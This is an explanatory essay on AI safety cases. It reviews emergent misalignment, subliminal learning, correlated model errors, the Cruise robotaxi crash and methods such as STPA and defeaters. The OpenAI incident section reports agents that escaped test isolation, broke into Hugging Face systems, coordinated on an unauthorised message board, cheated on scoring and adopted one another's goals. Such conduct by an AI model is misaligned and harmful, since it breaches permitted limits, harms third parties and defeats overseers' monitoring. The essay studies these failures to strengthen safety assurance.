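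Wang and colleagues also looked for a mechanism by breaking down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. They found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They also removed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on about 200 harmless examples.

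Training a misaligned model on safe examples may be a less dependable repair than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misaligned again.

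Domingues and colleagues compared eight models whose files anyone can download, fine-tuning each on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and excluded test items on the same subject as the training. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

**shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)**

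If a model gives deceptive answers 60% of the time before training and 77% after, the shift is 0.17 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.43. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect damage to the model rather than misalignment. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

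Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original trigger, produced an average score of 0.00 on the eight questions that many studies use, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A developer who asked only those eight questions would have concluded that the fine-tuning was harmless. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and relied mainly on language models to mark the answers, which weakens these results.

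Several groups have found that narrow training can have broad effects, so a company can't assume that it needs to retest only the skill it changed. But the experiments don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has such effects. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more strongly between similar tasks than between similar subjects, which could help testers. For example, a model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject tends to be a bad tutor in others.

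### Traits that pass through harmless data

Developers also train models on text written by other models. Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that unwanted traits can pass to the new model even after harmful text is filtered out, contrary to what a developer might claim in a safety case.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

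1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining numbers without mentioning cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes picks up the teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues reproduced this with preferences for several animals but found that it depends on how they trained the student. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small addition whose "rank" sets its size. For a layer of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, an addition of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference passed on most strongly at an intermediate rank, which was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers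 trained the whole model.

The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The table shows, for rank 32, how often a Qwen model that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves. The baseline rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
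| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

In each column, the rate is highest when the training and test prompts match. The model trained under the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves in nearly every answer under that prompt, but someone who tested it only under the Qwen prompt would have seen almost no sign of this. GS Yuasa's nail test on an ungrounded battery could likewise have missed failures that occur when the battery is grounded.

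Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, which fairly describes their results on open models. But the effect also appeared reliably in the original experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish the details of its method, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA is responsible there too. A liking for wolves is also harmless. The experiments show that inspecting the text is not enough, but they are weak evidence that dangerous traits commonly spread this way.

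### Defences that worsen other risks

A developer can protect an image classifier through adversarial training, which means training it on pictures altered to fool it. This can also make a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks and more likely to treat groups unfairly, according to *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for studying such effects. A safety case that tests each defence only against its intended risk will miss these effects.

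In *SoK*, a survey of this research, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) suggest that many of the interactions come from overfitting and memorisation, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Such a model may respond differently to those examples than to new ones, and an attacker can use the difference to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Duddu and colleagues used their explanation to predict two interactions that nobody had explored, then confirmed both by experiment, which supports the explanation better than a good fit with known results would.

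Checking every interaction takes much more work than checking each defence. Suppose a developer uses five defences and is worried about eight risks. That makes 40 pairs of a defence and a risk, of which the developer may have planned for only five. The defences can also interfere with one another, which adds ten more pairs to check.

Some of these interactions are helpful, because a defence against one risk can lower a second risk instead of raising it. Much of this research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so the effects may differ in size for frontier AI. The *Amulet* paper notes that nobody has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind these interactions.

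### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another. The check is most valuable if the second model is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how often models make the same mistakes, using existing records of their answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

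| Models compared | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A developer who chooses two of the best models from different companies may therefore get less independence than expected. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others. This overrated weaker models, because their mistakes were marked correct whenever the marking model had made the same ones.

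More recent studies also found that language models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Giving weak models equal votes probably explains part of the shortfall, but if the models had erred independently, their errors would have been spread more evenly across the wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers.

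These figures contradict the assumption that different models fail independently, so multiplying their error rates would understate the risk, as it did for pumps with a shared cause of failure. But they don't measure how often a monitor misses another model's errors, which is the rate a safety case needs. Agreement on wrong answers is also easier to measure in an exam than in an agent's work, where the monitor may see the agent's reasoning and look for a different kind of mistake.

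### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses two reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

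The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the engineering term for a stable stop that reduces the chance of another crash. Pulling over is usually sensible because a car stopped in traffic endangers others, and Cruise had faced public criticism for stranded robotaxis that blocked streets. The manoeuvre was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software did not establish that before the car moved.

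Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced a robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian to three errors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. The car treated the crash as a side impact. Exponent found no hardware or software fault behind the accident, so an analyst who listed only broken components would have missed this pathway.

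A remote operator connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that a robotaxi should not move after a collision until it has accounted for everyone nearby, and that waiting briefly for remote help would have been justified. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate. The other report, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, focused on Cruise's dealings with regulators and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. According to Cruise, California suspended its driverless permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision.

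Some Cruise staff called the accident an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence of events was unusual, but the designers only had to consider whether a person could be under the car after a collision.

The car eventually stopped because it detected abnormal wheel movement, though it had not detected that someone was trapped. Without this check, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Like the filters at WIPP, the check limited the harm from an accident that its designers had not considered.

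### The separate agents that worked together

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several models could attack computer systems by running many copies of them as agents, each with its own task. During these tests, agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The table compares the assumptions behind the tests with the findings in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

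| Assumption | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| The test environment is isolated | Agents gained access to the internet and to other companies' systems |
| Agents with different tasks work separately | They shared discoveries and divided up work on an unauthorised message board |
| Agents stop when a task seems impossible | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved |
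| Monitoring covers dangerous work | The monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these tests |
| Staff pass on early warnings | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but those handling an outage in July did not grasp its significance |

The second assumption has a large effect on a risk estimate. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. For a single agent the chance of making all three is one in a billion, and for 1,200 agents working separately it is about 1 in 830,000 that any of them will. If they share what they find, each discovery needs to be made only once:

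**chance that someone makes a given discovery = 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70**

**chance that the group has all three = 0.70³ ≈ 0.34**

These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that every agent can use what another finds. But it shows how a test that looks safe for each agent alone can be dangerous for all of them together.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do. This is a good way to avoid underestimating a model's ability, but it made the company more dependent on isolation. In a later test, the model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT.

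OpenAI concluded that both the models' behaviour and its own safeguards were at fault. It identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. It also accepted that it should have responded earlier to the warning signs. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved these monitors using what it learned from the incident, so their performance on the same events is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new incident.

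OpenAI also invited outside investigators, who worked at its offices for a total of six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised communication. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI says this effort was pointless because its scoring system did not include the check the agents were trying to satisfy.

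Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to review only the events of 7–13 July. That excluded both the May warnings and the following week, when agents attacked OpenAI's own network again. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

In August OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release. According to the Press Trust of India, another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.

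### What experiments and accidents can each establish

In an experiment, researchers can find out which condition makes the difference. Betley and colleagues could compare insecure code with secure code, and Nief and colleagues could change the system prompt while keeping the numbers the same. Accident investigators can rarely make such comparisons. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication resulted from training its models to work in teams. This is plausible, and would be another case of narrow training affecting behaviour elsewhere. But to test it properly, OpenAI would need to train a similar model without the teamwork and see whether the behaviour still appeared.

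Accidents, on the other hand, show that an assumption failed in a real system with safeguards around it. When a car has dragged a pedestrian along the road, the hazard is clearly serious, whereas readers of an experiment have to judge whether a student model's preference for wolves resembles a serious hazard. An accident can also reveal organisational failures that a laboratory experiment leaves out, such as a warning that doesn't reach the people who need it.

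These experiments and incidents were selected, so they can't show how often AI safety cases omit important interactions. One accident can't establish how rare such accidents are, though Cruise's chief executive may have been right to call its accident an "extremely rare event". The companies involved held most of the records and paid for or set the limits of the main investigations. Other researchers can repeat experiments on open models and challenge the conclusions, as Rao and colleagues did.

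### Where the comparison with chemistry breaks down

Many of these interactions resemble the chemical ones. A developer can combine defences that are acceptable individually and get a bad result, much as Los Alamos did when it mixed litter with nitrate salts. Conditions matter in both cases. Drying made the waste more dangerous, and the student model's preference for wolves depended on the system prompt. Subliminal learning was strongest at an intermediate rank, so testing only the highest rank would miss it, just as testing only the thickest layer of fibre would have missed the worst blockage of a reactor screen.

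The comparison with a chemical mixture fails when an AI system can search for another route after someone blocks the first. A mixture just reacts according to its composition and surroundings. OpenAI cleared its agents' message board in early July when it rebuilt the affected system, and by 8 July the agents had set up another board.

An agent that finds one route closed may put more effort into the others, so their probabilities rise. This undermines a basic feature of fault trees, in which making one branch less likely normally leaves the others unchanged and lowers the total risk. An analyst also can't treat a low success rate on one attempt as the risk for the whole task, because the agent can learn from each failure and try again.

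Methods that engineers developed for physical systems should carry over more easily to cases that involved no search, such as the Cruise accident and the experiments on correlated errors. AI developers have some advantages over chemists, because they can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions and can often read its reasoning afterwards. OpenAI's records show that some agents recognised the break-in as wrong and refused to join it, so researchers can compare their behaviour with that of the agents that took part.

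But a developer can't assume that a reassuring result about one model will hold for the next. Nitrates and wheat still react as they did in 2014, while the same training had very different effects on the eight models that Domingues and colleagues compared.

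## Handling unlisted failure pathways in an AI safety case

A result for one model may not hold for the next, so AI developers have to search for failure pathways again with each model, and they will still miss some. Engineers in older industries have methods for making that search more thorough and for limiting the damage from whatever it misses. Researchers have tried most of these methods on frontier AI only by working through a published or invented case, without access to a real system.

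### Searching for causes with STPA

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. Mylius applied one such method, STPA, which examines how control actions can become unsafe, to a safety-case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published earlier that year.

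The sketch concerns an AI agent that a company uses for its own research. The agent writes code, runs experiments and browses the web, and the company doesn't know whether to trust it. The risk is that the agent sends secret code outside the company. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent check its work. Suspicious work goes to a human auditor, and software clears the agent's memory between tasks.

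Mylius mapped who or what directs each part of this system, listed ways each control action could be unsafe, and worked out causes for four of them. The table gives examples from three of those four.

| Kind of cause | What goes wrong | Cause that Mylius made explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | Staff shut the agent down too late | Security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers |
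| Human | The auditor approves suspicious work | The agent has persuaded the auditor |
| Technical | The agent keeps information between tasks | A bug stops the memory from clearing fully |
| Feedback | Nobody notices the bug | Nothing confirms that the memory is gone |

The organisational cause is probably the most valuable one to identify, because no test of the agent or the monitors would reveal it. It also resembles the missed warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in.

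This was a single exercise by one analyst. Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He also started from one hazard on an existing list of 18, so he found new routes to a known harm, and the exercise can't show whether STPA would find an unlisted one. Work on narrower AI systems bears more directly on that question. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

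The usual complaint about STPA is that it takes too long for a company that releases models every few months. Mylius replies that analysts can start with the losses they fear most and reuse much of the work for the next model. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google estimates that fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, although the trial concerned the reliability of Google's services.

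Extending HAZOP, an older method, takes less work. HAZOP teams ask what happens if an output is missing or late, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI they should also ask what happens if it "is a lie" or "is biased".

### Recording doubts as defeaters

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's general method for safety cases, an analyst who finds a possible cause of harm adds it to the case as a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the method on the published template for a cyber inability argument. The developer first builds the positive argument, then looks for defeaters and tries to resolve them, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

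One claim in their worked example is that the company will take its model offline within a day of learning that the model is no longer safe. The evidence is a successful test of the emergency procedure. A side-claim, which spells out what the inference depends on, is that the test represents real conditions. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater, and a reviewer could raise any of them here:

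- A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim itself. The company might have taken a week to withdraw an earlier model.
- An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence. The record of the test might leave out a failed first attempt.
- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The staff might have known that the test was coming and that it would cost the company nothing.

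The developer can answer the third doubt with an unannounced drill, or change the system so that the shutdown no longer depends on a manager's decision. If neither is possible, whoever decides on approval has to accept the doubt as a residual risk or refuse to approve the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a finished case must deal with every defeater in one of these ways. Answered defeaters can stay in the file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see how the developer dealt with it.

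Eliminative argumentation, a related method, starts instead from the claim that the system is unsafe, and the writers try to refute each reason for believing it. This should help against confirmation bias because the writers have to look for problems before they can argue that the system is safe, but they can refute only the reasons they have listed.

Assurance 2.0 has the same limit, because its standard depends on what the people judging an argument can imagine. Bloomfield and Rushby want arguments to be "indefeasible", meaning that those people can't conceive of new information that would change their minds. This is a high standard, but a doubt about wheat litter at WIPP would have needed an answer only if someone had raised it.

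The method is more useful for exposing weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much a test result changes a belief, as well as how strong the belief is afterwards. Suppose a team is 90% sure that a model can't carry out an attack, and 92% sure after testing it. The test added only 2 percentage points to the team's confidence. A second test adds most when its result would be surprising if the claim were false, so a different kind of test usually adds more than repeating the first.

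### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in a small fragment of the cyber case with seven parts. If the claim needs all seven and their errors are independent, the developer must be 99.3% confident in each part to be 95% confident in the claim:

**0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95**

If a safety case depends on seven independent parts, 90% confidence in each gives only 48% confidence in the whole case. A case with 50 such parts would need 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can be this confident in claims that involve predictions, such as how executives will behave in an emergency. Separate lines of argument for the same conclusion would reduce the confidence needed in each, provided that they don't share a flaw.

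Practitioners are mostly sceptical of such calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute values mean little, and recommend using them only to compare versions of an argument or decide where to work next. Used that way, the figure of 99.3% still shows how little doubt a developer can leave in each part.

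### Using language models to raise doubts

Finding defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports early results on two systems, for which the models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Judging which suggestions are good is harder than generating them.

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) studied 171 defeaters that a language model had produced for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Two experts had scored whether each defeater identified a flaw, located it and explained why it mattered. On the explanations for the cruise control, the experts gave the same score 56% of the time, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance. Chance agreement was high because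 each expert gave top marks to at least two-thirds of these explanations, so the result is less bad than it looks. Agreement on the other scores was better but never strong.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on the experts' scores, and it imitated them fairly well. A developer could use such a program to discard vague suggestions, but not to judge whether a well-worded doubt is true or important, because the experts didn't score that. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's warning that a general search for defeaters may not replace a safety analysis.

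Barrett and colleagues used language models differently, to estimate how likely a doubt is to be right. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the roles of various experts and let them revise their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then assessed eight doubts about the cyber template and gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. One of the seven was that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. The panel gave a probability of 19% to the eighth doubt, that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning.

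Repeating the whole procedure ten times changed each estimate by only a few percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but it could still be inaccurate, because 50 copies of one model have the same blind spots whatever roles they play. The panel had also avoided extreme probabilities on the forecasting questions. The estimates for seven quite different doubts may therefore cluster around two-thirds more because of the model's tendencies than because of the doubts' merits.

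### Limiting harm from an unknown route

A developer can also assume that harm has started by a route nobody listed, and ask what would keep it small. This corresponds to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's advice to assume a violent reaction in a waste drum without naming the chemicals. For an AI agent, a simple version of the calculation is:

**greatest harm = number of copies × fastest rate of harm per copy × time until all of them stop**

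Suppose 20 copies of an agent can each spend at most $500 an hour, and staff can stop them all within four hours. The company can then lose at most $40,000 through their spending, whether the cause is a bug, a thief or a misunderstood instruction. Analysts don't need to know the cause to calculate this maximum, but the spending limit and the shutdown must still work when the agent fails.

Barrett and colleagues' example includes a bound of this kind. Its hypothetical developer claims it can detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no new type of attack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. The developer doesn't have to predict the attack, but the bound relies on past attacks, most of them by people working at human speed, and leaves out damage done before detection. Barrett and colleagues add that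 it covers only financial harm.

A safety case is firmer when it rests on physical limits. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a much stronger argument than a calculation that such an explosion is unlikely. Some AI systems can be confined in a similar way, with safeguards that don't depend on understanding why the AI went wrong. For example, a conventional navigation system can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a fixed block of airspace, and a self-driving shuttle can run on its own fenced track.

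The harm from general-purpose models is much harder to bound. The hypothetical plutonium store can't release more than it holds, but a thief can copy a stolen file a million times, and nobody can make a leaked secret private again. An agent may also expand its own access, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Because the developer doesn't know everything that customers will do with a model, a harm that is minor for each user may become serious across millions of them.

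Tight limits also make a system less useful. An agent with no internet access, passwords or money can do little damage, but it can't do much work either. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that preparing for unforeseen events can make a system more expensive and worse at handling foreseen ones. A sensible compromise is to keep the tightest limits on irreversible actions and relax the others as experience accumulates.

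### Margins and staged exposure

NASA's margin for uncounted risks starts from a calculated risk, which AI developers rarely have. They can instead leave a margin on what they do measure. If experts think a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on a test, the developer might require safeguards from a score of 40. This margin allows for poor testing and for improvements to the model after release, but not for dangers that have no test.

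Nuclear engineers also set margins by designing for the worst credible event of each kind, such as the largest tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit the building. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to list a set of such events that covers AI adequately.

Staged exposure depends less on a list of failure pathways. The developer gives a few people access, watches what happens and then admits more. Bloomfield and Rushby call the engineering version bootstrapping. It starts from the fact that testing alone is weak evidence of reliability. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours this way would take more than 110,000 years of testing.

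Prior knowledge of the design greatly extends the predictions that testing can support. If engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. Ten thousand hours of testing, which ten copies can complete in about six weeks, would then support 100,000 hours of use in the first year. If nothing goes wrong in that year, the record will support operating a larger fleet in the next.

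Koopman, who analysed the Cruise accident, objects that bootstrapping exposes the earliest users to the greatest risk, and that tests and experience alone don't justify it. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the estimated risk must be tolerable from the first day, and that later experience only lowers the estimate. Koopman accepts the method when there are good reasons for confidence beforehand.

For frontier AI, those reasons are mostly missing. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves think nobody understands machine-learning systems well enough to establish such confidence from their design. Without it, a developer who wants a 50% chance of no failure can only double the total exposure at each stage, which is slow. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a new version of the model, a new tool or a new group of users can break that assumption. The worst case would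 be a model that behaves well only while it has little freedom, because each successful stage would give it more freedom.

Staged exposure is still worthwhile because a failure among 100 users usually does less harm than the same failure among 100 million. This holds even if the earlier stages provide no evidence about the later ones, as long as the harm can't spread beyond the people who have access.

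### Stating in advance when the case expires

Before it has a product to defend, a developer can write down which observations would lead it to withdraw the safety case. Self-driving car engineers use safety performance indicators for this. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold casts doubt on a particular claim in the safety case.

Suppose the main claim is that a car won't hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim is that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong, and the company can find this out before anyone is hurt. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for indicators that track whether claims like these hold.

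An AI company could count how often agents try to reach an unapproved address, how many planted attacks its monitor misses and how long staff take to respond to an alarm. In a dynamic safety case, the company updates the argument with measurements like these while the system is in use. Lee and colleagues describe a set of tools for this. One builds the case and revises it after each round of tests, another lets a regulator or auditor check it, and a third stores approved versions so that outsiders can trace changes. This approach would suit companies that build on someone else's model, which may change without notice.

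Engineers usually derive indicators from claims already in the safety case, so an unlisted failure pathway may not change any of them. Broad measurements are more likely to detect it. The air monitor at WIPP detected the burst drum because it responded to radioactivity from any source, and a count of unexplained network connections could serve the same purpose for an AI agent. However, broad measurements also produce more false alarms, which people learn to ignore.

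Somebody also has to act when a threshold is crossed, and a company under commercial pressure may instead decide that the threshold was too strict. As a partial remedy, Mylius's organisational finding suggests letting someone outside the research team stop the system without the research managers' consent.

### Independent challenge and shared incidents

People who build a model want it to be safe and want to release it, and both wishes affect how they judge the evidence. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, assigned to find flaws in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that critics also write a counter-case, a complete argument that the system is unsafe. This takes more work than listing objections, but it lets a decision-maker compare two explanations of the same evidence.

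Outsiders need access to the system and some say over what they examine. OpenAI set narrow limits on the outside review of the Hugging Face break-in.

Sharing incident reports lets one developer learn of a failure pathway from another's accident. In civil aviation, airlines and manufacturers report incidents promptly, investigators study them, and the Federal Aviation Administration can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-term safety, even if aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. AI developers may gain less, because a repair to one model may not work on another.

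The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) require some AI developers to report incidents, but neither requires a safety case. The EU law requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models adversarially, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days.

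The EU defines an incident as serious only if it leads to actual harm, such as a death or major disruption to infrastructure, so developers may not have to report the near misses that could reveal an unlisted pathway with the least harm. California's definition is somewhat wider because it includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Under both laws, the reports go to government, so other developers learn the details only if officials or the company pass them on.

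### A safety-case fragment before and after

The following example is invented. A company wants its staff to use an AI agent that writes code.

```
BEFORE

The coding agent poses no unacceptable cyber risk
  |-- It cannot break into outside systems
  |     Evidence: it failed all 300 test attacks
  |-- The monitor would stop an attempt
        Evidence: it caught 98 of 100 planted attempts

AFTER

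Until 31 March, 20 copies of the coding agent can work on
internal projects without unacceptable cyber risk
  |-- A single copy is unlikely to break into outside systems
  |     Evidence: it failed all 300 test attacks
  |     Doubt 1: copies might share what they discover
  |     Answer: 20 copies with a shared notebook also failed
  |-- The monitor would stop most attempts
  |     Evidence: it caught 98 of 100 planted attempts
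  |     Doubt 2: real attempts may look different
  |     OPEN: the safety director accepts this for 20 copies
  |-- Harm by an unlisted route would stay small
  |     Evidence: the agent has no customer data or money,
  |     its passwords expire daily, and staff shut down all
  |     copies within 6 minutes in a surprise drill
  |     Doubt 3: a copy might get into other company systems
  |     Answer: outside testers tried for two weeks and failed
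  |-- The safety director withdraws the agent if
        - any copy contacts an unapproved address
        - the monitor catches fewer than 95 of 100 planted
          attempts in the monthly test
        - the model, its tools or its instructions change
```

Both versions use the same test results for a single copy and for the monitor, but the second draws a weaker conclusion. Three hundred failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence, so the second version replaces "cannot" with "is unlikely to". Its main claim also specifies a date, a number of copies and a place of use. If the company wants 2,000 copies, it has to reopen the second doubt.

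The second version also gives an outsider more to check, such as whether the company recorded a connection to an unapproved address. Its weakest part is the answer to the third doubt. Human testers failed for two weeks, but that is modest evidence about an agent that can work continuously and try thousands of approaches. A reviewer might reasonably insist on marking that doubt as open too.

### Endless doubt and false assurance

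Critics can always raise another doubt, and if developers had to answer every one, they could never release anything, including systems that would prevent more harm than they cause. Assurance 2.0 partly addresses this by requiring critics to identify which part of the argument they doubt. They can object that "the copies might share discoveries", but not just that "something might go wrong". Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking these doubts, called defeaters, by how much they would damage the argument, how likely they are to be right and how much work it would take to resolve them.

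The amount of doubt to tolerate should also depend on the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could reverse it. A company can accept several open doubts about 20 copies of an agent that it can switch off in minutes. It should accept far fewer before publishing a model's files, because it can't recall them. An open doubt may be a good enough reason to delay a decision that could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. If so, blocking the system because of that doubt is not a flaw in the method.

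The opposite worry is that these measures, like Nimrod's safety case, produce more paperwork and more confidence without making anything safer. A record of 50 answered doubts could be more persuasive than a plain argument, even if all 50 were trivial. In the fault-tree experiments, people allowed too little for missing branches, which suggests that readers would make little allowance for doubts missing from the record.

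Mylius takes the Nimrod criticism seriously and recommends that analysts concentrate on the worst losses and turn their findings into safety requirements. A reviewer could similarly ask which defeaters led the developer to change the design, restrict access or run a new experiment. If none did, the search for defeaters was probably a formality.

Greenblatt doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because securing models and ruling out scheming may be too difficult in the time available. Mylius replies that a search for causes would still improve the risk assessments behind whatever decision the companies make. He proposes a small trial inside a company. One or two people would apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with the hazards found by the company's current methods, and record the cost.
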